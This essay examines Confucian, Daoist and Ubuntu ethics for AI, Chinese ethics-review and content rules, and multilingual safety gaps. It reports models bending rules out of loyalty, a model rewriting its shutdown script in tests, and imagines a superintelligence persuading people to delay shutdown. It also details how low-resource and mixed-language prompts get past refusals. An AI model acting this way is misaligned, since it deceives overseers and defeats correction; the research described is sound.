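In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, Confucius complains that people call a son filial just for feeding his parents. People feed dogs and horses too, he says, so without respect there is no difference. He also tells a duke that good government means the ruler acting as a ruler, the father as a father and the son as a son. The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read passages like these as "role ethics". On this reading, people's duties come from their relationships. Fulfilling a duty takes the right attitude as well as the right result, and people acquire that attitude through practice.

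The son has therefore not done his duty by buying his mother a companion, however good it is. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would probably approve if she became happier. A defender of individual rights would ask whether she had agreed. A Confucian can accept that her happiness and consent matter and still object that the son is losing the practice of caring for her. Pak-Hang Wong makes a related argument in *Rituals and Machines* (2019) about technology that lets people's moral skills decay. On this view, designers should make the companion draw the son back into caring for her, for example by prompting him to ring on Sundays, and should count fewer visits as a failure of the product.

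Chinese regulators have not taken this advice. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026. The rules ban virtual family members and partners for minors but list care of the elderly among the uses the government encourages.

Loyalty poses a problem for the Confucian argument. When a governor boasted of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that where he came from, fathers and sons covered for each other. An AI agent built to honour its role might cover for its employer in the same way. According to the same newsletter, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in dilemmas where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight misbehaved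 more than 65 per cent of the time. One trigger was loyalty to a particular party, which led the models to bend rules that protected everyone else.

Confucians can answer that a good son or minister must remonstrate with a superior who does wrong, as the *Classic of Filial Piety* requires. But the superior still makes the decision. An agent that protests once against an order to falsify the accounts and then carries it out is not much better than one that obeys without protest.

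### A Daoist argument about machines and the mind

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from roughly the fourth to the second century BC, tells of Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, who sees an old gardener climbing down into a well with a jar to fetch water. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a weighted lever that would water a hundred plots a day. The gardener knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. He says that where there are machines there is machine work, and that people who do machine work end up with a machine heart. He argues that tools shape the minds of their users, and that people who are always calculating how to save effort lose the simplicity they need to live well, which extra water doesn't make up for.

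Suppose a student lets a model write all her letters to friends. The letters improve, her friends enjoy them, nobody is harmed and she uses the model by choice, so a utilitarian or a rights theorist would have little to object to. Someone who sees ethics as cultivating character would tell her to write the letters herself, even if she writes them badly.

Later in the same story, Zigong tells Confucius about the conversation, and Confucius replies that the gardener looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside. This is a good reply, because the plots have to be watered, and a farmer with a bad back and six children can't refuse the well-sweep as the gardener does. Another passage in the *Zhuangzi* describes the well-sweep more favorably, as a thing that people pull and that doesn't pull people. This suggests a more usable test for AI than refusing it altogether. A translation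 tool that someone picks up and puts down would pass, while a video feed designed to keep them watching would probably fail.

### Zeng Yi on living with superintelligence

Zeng Yi, whose institute tests models for the city of Beijing, starts his moral reasoning with AI that doesn't exist yet. In a 2025 paper on what they call "super co-alignment", he and his colleagues say they expect AI to become far more intelligent than people and think it may escape human control. They also doubt that people can keep imposing their values one-way on such an AI indefinitely, because it would have some autonomy and keep learning.

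They therefore propose two layers of protection. In the outer layer, automated tools help evaluate and correct the AI, but people keep the final decision. In the inner layer, the AI has some understanding of itself and others, through which it develops empathy and puts human well-being first without being told to. Humans and AI would then shape their shared values together over many rounds.

In most accounts of alignment, whether based on rights or welfare, the goal is to serve human interests, and AI is a means to that goal. Zeng thinks people should change too, and that advanced AI should have some say in the rules that govern both. A safety institute that agreed with him would fund work on building something like empathy into models, as well as work on monitoring and off switches.

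An AI that helps to revise the standards can also weaken them. For example, if people and a superintelligent AI review their shared rules every year, the AI could persuade them each time to slightly lengthen the notice period before anyone may switch it off. After ten years the notice period might be six months, even though each change seemed reasonable when people approved it. Zeng's safeguard is that people keep the final decision, but this helps less if the AI has been influencing their judgement. Testers would also struggle to tell real empathy from a good imitation, especially now that models can recognise tests.

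### An Ubuntu argument from relationships

Ubuntu is a family of moral ideas from southern Africa, best known through the Nguni saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Much of the tradition is oral, so philosophers have had to turn it into explicit theories. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, proposed in 2007 that an act is right to the extent that it promotes harmony, by which he means people sharing a way of life and caring about one another's good. In a 2021 essay, he used African values to argue that AI should not maximise utility. His four reasons concern human dignity, the rights of groups, the priority of family and the place of self-sacrifice.

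Suppose a lender in Nairobi scores borrowers with a model that uses records of whom they phone. If a borrower falls behind, the lender's software messages her friends and relatives. She and everyone in her contacts agreed to this. Defaults fall and loans get cheaper. A utilitarian might approve, and a strict believer in consent would find it hard to object. A defender of Ubuntu would say that the lender is wrong to use friendship as collateral, even though everyone agreed. On this view, a community should have a say over data that describe its members' relationships, because no single member can sign those away. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Sabelo Mhlambi, 2020) similarly applies Ubuntu to AI governance by treating a person as someone who exists in relationships.

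But somebody has to speak for the community, and a gay man in a conservative town may have good reason to fear an AI model that promotes harmony as his neighbours understand it. The philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in *The End of Ubuntu* (2013) that ubuntu had become a project of elites, detached from the small communities that once gave it meaning. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye proposed a moderate communitarianism, in which individuals keep some rights against the group. This protects the man in the example, but it brings communitarianism much closer to the rights-based view it was supposed to replace.

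### Do cultures really disagree?

None of these arguments represents a whole culture. Aristotle also thought that people become good by practice, and European feminists have built an ethics of care around relationships. Chinese officials nevertheless describe the disagreements as ones between blocs of countries. In *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, writes that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries balance the individual's interests against the public's and put more weight on a fair chance to develop. The journal blames this difference for disputes over autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data.

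The largest relevant study is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

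Three preferences stood out. The figures show how much more often respondents spared the first group than the second.

| Preference | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 58 |
| More people over fewer | 51 |
| Young over old | 49 |

A gap of 49 points means respondents spared the young about three times as often as the old. The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less strongly. Those in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, favoured humans over pets less strongly. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger number.

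This gives only limited support to Qiushi's picture. The Eastern cluster's weaker preference for the young looks like Confucian respect for elders, but the cluster included Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as Japan and Taiwan. Developing countries were also split between clusters. The clusters differed mostly in the strength of preferences that were common almost everywhere.

The study also has serious limits. Participants chose to visit the site, and those who gave demographic details were mostly young, educated men. The scenarios specified who would die, which no real car can predict with certainty. Participants could not say that the car should ignore age and sex, and most people chose that option when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered it in a 2020 follow-up. Most importantly, the experiment recorded choices but not reasons, so it could not distinguish people who saved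 an old woman out of respect for age from those who saved her because she was crossing legally.

### Ethics review in China

Chinese ethics committees have much less room for such arguments, because two sets of rules determine what they examine. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies set out the general procedure for all fields of research in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other agencies added rules for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation.

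| | 2023 measures | 2026 AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations in AI, medicine or life sciences whose research touches sensitive ethical areas | Universities, research and medical institutions, companies and others that do AI research or development |
| What triggers review | Research on people or animals, or other risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development | AI work that may raise ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development |
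| Time to decide | Usually 30 days | 30 days, longer in complex cases |
| Appeal | In writing to the same committee, with no deadline | To the same body within three working days |

A draft of the 2026 rules required committees only "where conditions permit", according to Concordia's newsletter, but the final version dropped this phrase. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review.

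The Hangzhou company would first send its committee a plan for the companion, including its algorithms, data sources and intended users, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must meet, they must have expertise in AI technology, ethics and law between them, and two-thirds of those present must approve. They consider human well-being, fairness, whether users can control the system, transparency, accountability and privacy. Two members can do a simplified review if the project's risks are no greater than those of daily life, but the project goes back to the full procedure if there is any doubt or disagreement.

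Some projects then need a second review, by experts whom a ministry or provincial government appoints. The 2026 list has three kinds:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

None of these clearly covers a general-purpose model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If such a model reaches the second review at all, it will probably be because it can influence public opinion.

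Even then, a developer can skip the second review if its model already needs registration or approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, provided that those procedures include ethical requirements. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) explains that this reduces the burden on companies. The exemption makes sense where both reviews would check the same thing, but the internet regulator's procedure concentrates on content, so a public chatbot could avoid review by outside ethics experts because censors had already looked at it.

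If the committee refuses a project, it has to give reasons. The applicant can appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee decides again within seven working days. Neither set of rules provides for a further appeal to an independent body. An organisation that goes ahead without approval can face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, though the 2023 measures make the organisation itself primarily responsible for investigating. The committee also checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list, and can suspend or end them.

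The committee works for the applicant, which is an obvious weakness. The rules require organisations to protect its independence, and the 2023 measures require some outside members. Hospitals in many countries review their own research in much the same way, but their committees have decades of cases to learn from. An AI committee may have to judge an unfamiliar system a month before its company's biggest launch. The rules don't require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders can't easily find out how often they refuse approval.

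The system is still taking shape. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the ministry began trials in provinces with national AI pilot zones. The trials aim to set up committees and turn their experience into technical standards. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that CAICT, the ministry's think tank, planned to speed up work on its own service centre in the second half of the year. The centre would both review projects and advise companies. The rules bar a centre from doing both the first and the second review of a project, but they don't bar it from advising a company and then reviewing that company's application.

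"Public order" also gives committees a political task. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft of the 2026 rules, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services (Draft for Public Feedback)*, and wrote in its introduction that committees would have to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

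### How state requirements enter a model

The state's influence on a model's values begins with its training data. In a document published in February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, told developers to sample each source of data and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or harmful. The national standard of March 2025 grew out of this work and, as China Media Project explains, covers how data is filtered and how people label it. A model learns from labellers' judgements which answers are good.

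The developer then tests the model. Under the 2024 document, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent of those on a permitted list, which included questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A model that avoided politics altogether would therefore fail, so developers had to train models to discuss politics from an acceptable point of view.

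Before launch, the developer files the model with the internet regulator, whose staff may test it with their own questions. People who download the model avoid the filters on the company's website, but the model still has the political views trained into it.

China Media Project got uneven results when it asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about how well the government protects ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and added praise for official efforts. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, Colville put the question to DeepSeek's model five times. Three replies followed the Party line, but the other two were fairly neutral and recommended the World Uyghur Congress, a fierce critic of Beijing.

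Not all of this is censorship. Some of the standard's 31 risks match international ones, and a rule that stops a model from discriminating against job applicants would be reasonable anywhere. Chinese researchers also have their own ideas about safe answers. Colville found that a set of safety questions from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory included one from a child who wanted to persuade their mother that boys may wear skirts. Another set, from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University, included a question about why Kazakhs needn't worry about Japan's release of waste water from Fukushima. That question mixes environmental concern with a government campaign.

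Asking whom a rule protects and whether people may argue with it helps distinguish ethics from censorship. The standard contains both. Its rule against leaking medical records is ethical because it protects patients, and lawyers in China can propose a better one. Its rule against discussing 4 June is censorship, since it protects the government from its own citizens, who can't openly challenge it. Combining the two kinds of rule in one score makes it hard to interpret. With an overall pass mark of 90 per cent, a model could handle every political question perfectly, do badly on discrimination and still pass.

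The official language makes the distinction harder to see. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua on President Xi's July speech, says that the common values of all humanity should shape AI's values. The Party's usual list of these values includes democracy and freedom. Yet the sample test questions that accompanied the standard treated Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

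Some models from outside China also have political blind spots. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites a study of ten leading models by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The models, some of them from outside China, refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries but only 14 per cent for more permissive ones. Training data from censored societies could produce such a gap without a government order. HRIC's own test points more directly to state control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi and 4 June 1989 but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump.

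### Why are many people in China sceptical of extinction warnings?

The Straits Times reports a cultural and a political explanation for this scepticism. The cultural explanation is that Chinese tradition sees AI as part of nature, while Western stories prepare people for an apocalypse. The political explanation is confidence that Beijing could simply cut the power, black out the internet and arrest those responsible.

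It isn't clear how sceptical people in China are about AI. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 per cent believed the harms could outweigh the benefits. But a student could expect AI to do a great deal of good and also think it had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The students also belong to a small elite, so their optimism is weak evidence of what people think elsewhere, such as in a factory town in Henan.

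Culture is the weaker explanation, at least for experts and officials. If culture explained their attitudes, those attitudes would be fairly stable and shared by most people who grew up in the tradition. Yet in 2015 Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that surpass people, and Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have both warned of catastrophe. Chinese ethicists have taken up the subject too. For example, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, discusses risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

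Official language has also changed faster than a culture could. According to DigiChina, Xi's July 2026 speech was the first in which he is known to have mentioned losing control of AI specifically, though it is unclear whether he meant what alignment researchers mean. Matt Sheehan, a China scholar cited by jacquesthibs, calls Qiushi's November warning about human survival the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

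The political explanation fits officials' behaviour better. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while China's leaders mainly weigh speed against control, meaning the Party's command of information, data and social order. The best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, putting political security first, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and home-grown technology, but did not suggest slowing down. The government's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 per cent adoption by 2030.

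Lee's account explains what officials worry about most, which isn't quite the same as why they discount the risk of extinction. A minister for state security would probably put political security first whatever he thought of superintelligence. Lee also finds a smaller community in China that worries about frontier risks but has much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. Scepticism in policy may therefore reflect who holds power more than what most experts believe.

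Confidence in the state is also more limited than the political explanation suggests. Qiushi wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that no single country can manage AI's risks alone. Chinese police also can't seize copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded in Brazil or Germany, so confidence in the state would be misplaced for those models.

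Public opinion is harder to explain because the two causes overlap. Trust in government may be partly cultural, and censorship removes some of the news that would weaken it. The source of a warning probably matters too, as Chan's comparison with climate policy suggests. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from American companies that compete with Chinese ones.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would show people in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore the same warning, randomly attributed to an American executive or a Chinese scientist. Half the respondents would first read that a leading model had rewritten its own shutdown script in tests. If culture is the main cause, people in all three places should give similar answers whatever they read. If confidence in the state is the main cause, the shutdown story should change the most minds among those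 who trust the government to switch off a dangerous model.

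## How does language obstruct safety research and safe models?

Language causes two problems for AI safety. First, people in different countries misread one another's research and policies, or never see them. Second, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Yoruba or Tajik. Good translation helps more with the first problem than the second.

### What *anquan* means in one official sentence

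The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so English translators have to pick one word or print both. Translators at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain in a footnote to a draft Chinese AI law that they chose case by case. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* prints both words. So does Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, in which the head of the internet regulator promises to maintain "safety/security bottom lines". Printing both is accurate, but readers still have to work out which one the speaker meant.

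The choice matters most in short official sentences. In July 2024, for example, the Third Plenum set the goal to 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision system". The grammar doesn't show whether AI is the source of the danger or the thing in danger, so the sentence has at least three readings.

| Meaning of *anquan* | What the new system would check |
|---|---|
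| Safety of people | Whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, or act against its users |
| Security of the model | Whether an attacker could steal its weights or tamper with its training data |
| Security of the state | Whether its answers could cause unrest or reveal secrets |

China Media Project (2024) translates the phrase as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) quotes a version that calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Both use "safety", but "AI security" would also have been a correct translation, and a reader in Washington would then probably have taken the sentence to be about cyber defence or censorship.

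The surrounding text doesn't make clear whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security" here. The clause ends a paragraph on public safety that also uses *anquan* for workplace accidents, food and medicines, biological hazards and computer networks. English writers would normally use "safety" for workplace accidents, food and medicines, and "security" for computer networks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published two months later, suggests that officials meant all three. Its official English version promises every effort to ensure "AI safety" and, in the same sentence, prompt action against risks to national security. China Media Project found that the framework's risks also include threats to "ideological security" and to traditional ideas about jobs, childbirth and education. A translator who picks a single English word therefore makes the policy look narrower than it is.

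The same ambiguity lies behind a disagreement about the pledges that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. The Chinese title has only *anquan*, while the English version has "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity between the pledges and foreign thinking about catastrophic risks. China Media Project objected that the companies probably understood *anquan* as the state's content standard does, with political security first. Each could be right about part of the pledge, because red-teaming can test for advice on nerve agents as well as remarks about Taiwan, and the word *anquan* doesn't show how much effort a company puts into each.

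The meaning of *anquan* may also be changing. In Asia Society's account of the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo writes that the word had mostly meant public safety and social stability, but that this was beginning to change. A safety researcher there joked that he could have written President Xi's remarks on safety himself. But people close to the regulators told another visitor, Alvin Wang Graylin, that in practice the word still meant security and control of information. Foreign readers therefore need to know who is using the word to tell which meaning is intended.

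### Alignment and loss of control in Chinese

The usual Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), which also describes lining up the margins of a page. Writers often expand it to *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment". The English term can mean simply that a model does what its developer intends, but the longer Chinese phrase refers explicitly to values, which in China may mean the state's "core socialist values". An engineer who reports better value alignment could mean that the model deceives its users less, or that it describes Taiwan in the way the state approves.

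Small translation choices also affect how serious a problem sounds. ChinAI translates 价值对齐失效, from a CAICT report, as "value alignment lapses". Engineers use the last two characters, *shixiao*, for a part that has stopped working, so "failure" might be closer than "lapse", which sounds temporary.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), also describes a skidding car or a spreading epidemic. According to China Daily, the 2025 version of TC260's framework warns of a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that extremists could learn how to make a weapon, which English-speaking safety researchers would call misuse. An analyst who counted *shikong* in Chinese policy documents would therefore overestimate official concern about AI escaping human control. The analyst could also miss passages that describe such an escape in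 other words, such as the 2024 version's warning about AI competing with people for control.

### Who can read whose work

Chinese safety researchers publish much of their technical work in English because the leading conferences require it. Foreigners can therefore read most of the papers, but far fewer can read the Chinese-language standards, official speeches and arguments that explain what Chinese developers will do with the results. A student in Chengdu or Dakar needs good English even to find out whether the subject interests her, because the main discussion forums, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, are in English, and so are the best-known introductory courses, such as those of BlueDot Impact in London.

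Safety research also focuses mainly on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28 per cent of matches that were about something else, and recorded which languages the rest studied.

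| Year | English only | Other languages, or several | Share of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The gap that Yong and colleagues describe widened in absolute terms, from 5 papers to 83, but the last column, calculated from their counts, shows no clear trend. Research on other languages has grown about as fast as research on English, though from a very low base. Chinese came second, with roughly a tenth as many papers as English. Most other languages appeared only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so must have given it little attention.

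About half of the English-only papers didn't state which language they covered, while all the papers covering other languages named them. Readers can easily mistake a result about English for a result about language models in general. Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

Important books on AI safety have been translated into Chinese fairly quickly. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out in Chinese in 2015, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in 2020. *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the American writer Brian Christian, did not appear in Chinese until 2023. Its Chinese title means "human-machine alignment", which does not specify whether machines adjust to people or people to machines. Books work well for arguments that stay relevant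 for years, but they are less useful for following recent findings, such as the failure of a testing method.

Less Chinese material reaches English readers, and a few people translate or summarize most of it. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI alongside his job as a professor, translated the main points of the CAICT report and asked readers for help with the rest. That report cites a German laboratory's study of jailbreaks and an international list of security flaws in language models, so its writers clearly follow work in English. Concordia AI's newsletter once covered three months in one late issue because its staff had been busy with the Paris summit and other research. After the final rules on AI ethics review came out in April 2026, CSET was still translating MIIT's text, though the newsletter Geopolitechs had a full English version.

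Delays like these matter because analysts often infer Chinese policy from small changes in wording. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the state planning agency called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, which was slightly more specific than its brief mention the year before. Someone reading in English could not detect such a change if two translators had used different words for the same Chinese phrase.

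### What machine translation fixes

Machine translation has made readers much less dependent on these few people for ordinary reading. A researcher in Brussels can get a readable English version of a Chinese standard within minutes. The software still has to choose an English word for *anquan*, but she can have it print the Chinese term beside each translation. It is less useful for working out which of many documents officials take seriously.

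Translating safety tests is harder, because a translated question must preserve the harm being tested as well as the meaning. Yong and colleagues warn that machine translation often loses harms specific to a culture and can add biases, such as gender stereotypes. Canada's safety institute found that software translating test questions into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of the output. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that questions about weapons can contain dangerous details, which an unvetted translation service might leak.

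### Why safety training transfers imperfectly

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of good and bad answers, mostly in English. Early research found that the effect of this training only partly carries over to other languages. *All Languages Matter* had described the problem by 2023, and *The Language Barrier* (2024) measured it in Llama 2, a model from Meta. Safety training cut the rate of harmful answers from 77 to 36 per cent in five widely used languages, including English and Chinese. In five low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Mongolian, the rate fell only from 80 to 57 per cent.

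Low-resource languages have little text or labelled data for training and testing AI models. Many of their speakers already use AI. According to *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, organisations in Nigeria and Ghana are deploying frontier models in health, law and government without safety tests in their users' languages.

Poor tokenisation makes the shortage of data worse. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and the tokeniser, which splits the text, has usually been trained on mostly English text. A common English word such as "poison" may be one token, while its Telugu equivalent breaks into several fragments that mean little alone. The model then has to combine the fragments before it can connect the word with anything it learned about danger. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) says that newer tokenisers handle other languages better, but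 that developers have often added those languages late, to a model built around English.

People also mix languages, and may start a sentence in Hindi and finish it in English without noticing. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises tests in which harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in plain English and about 69 per cent in mixed language. The models gave less weight to the words that signalled danger and more to harmless words nearby. A correction that restored the weight on the danger words recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety. The researchers found the same weakness in messages from ordinary users who were not trying to attack the models.

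Outsiders miss some harms altogether. Yong and colleagues point out that in South-East Asia "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has supposedly adopted Western values. A filter that looks for swear words will pass it. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health in 12 South Asian languages. The safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time, though full agreement is a demanding standard, since a different verdict in just one language, such as Sinhala or Odia, would count as disagreement.

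Corrections made after training can also fail to transfer from English to other languages. Banerjee and colleagues report experiments that corrected a fact inside a model using English and then tested the model in eight languages. The correction often did not reach Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer who fixes a dangerous answer in English may therefore leave it in place for Tamil speakers, and a test in English would not reveal the problem.

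### How large is the gap now?

Some recent measurements show a very large gap. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports the following rates for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| English | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% |

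Another AI model graded the responses and may have counted some muddled Tajik as compliance, so the highest figures probably exaggerate how much useful help a criminal would get. But even the Belarusian rate is five times the English one. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern across several families of models, which refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones.

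The opposite result comes from Stanford University. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in ten languages and collected 1.9 million answers. To separate the possible causes of a failure, they used item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to tell a weak pupil from a hard question. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

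P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The first bracket is the model's strength, which combines its general robustness (θ) with an adjustment for the language (δ). The second is the difficulty, which combines how hard the prompt is in English (β), how hard the language is overall (γ) and how much harder this particular prompt becomes in that language (τ). α measures how well the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50 per cent when strength equals difficulty.

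Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 failed most often in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of the prompts in English but only 12.3 per cent in Bengali, while GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.

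The figure of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because Zhang and colleagues ran most models at four settings and counted each setting separately. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, so the reversal probably involves about half a dozen models. Still, it is a real change from the 2024 study that produced MultiJail, the set of 3,150 prompts Zhang and colleagues used. In that study, according to a review by Mustafa and Wu, low-resource languages produced about three times as many harmful answers as high-resource ones. The prompts are old and public, so developers may have trained their models to handle them safely. But developers have evidently also made their models safer in languages such as Swahili, at least for fairly direct requests.

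The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The worst figures come mainly from small open-weight models and the best from large commercial ones. This is a problem for a clinic or start-up with little money, which may only be able to run a small model on its own computers.

### Safety that comes from not understanding

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that a model didn't understand the question. Suppose someone asks in Yoruba how to poison a neighbour's well and the model replies with a confused paragraph about cooking. Most tests would score this as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had people label whether each model had understood. In Yoruba, poor comprehension did more than safety training to limit what the models would discuss. In Pidgin, cultural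 stereotypes got past the safeguards more often than any other kind of harm.

Safety of this kind could disappear when a developer improves the model's Yoruba. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, offers some reassurance, because GPT-5.2 understood more than the older GPT-4o and gave fewer harmful answers. It also compared translated English prompts with prompts that mention African institutions and situations. The local prompts exposed more failures, so tests that rely on translation probably underestimate the risk.

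Incomprehension doesn't fully explain why models fail to refuse harmful requests. In the study that found a 43.9 per cent refusal rate, researchers also measured how often the models' internal activity ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Most of the 23 languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the models seldom refused. In those languages, the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this seldom led to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that incomprehension accounted for only 2.2 per cent of Grok's answers.

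The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model detects that a Swahili request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a developer can strengthen the link between detection and refusal without much new Swahili text. If the model can't understand Yoruba, the developer has to train it to do so before training it on what to refuse.

### The safety institutes' joint test

Safety institutes and government offices from nine members of an international network, led by Singapore, have tried to measure the gap with the help of native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent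 crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model marked every answer, and people who knew the language checked the marks.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The gap between languages was modest, with every language within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Both models did worst against deliberate attacks, where the share of acceptable answers fell to around 50 per cent in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in several other languages. These averages come from a single run of two older models, so they are weak evidence about the models people use now.

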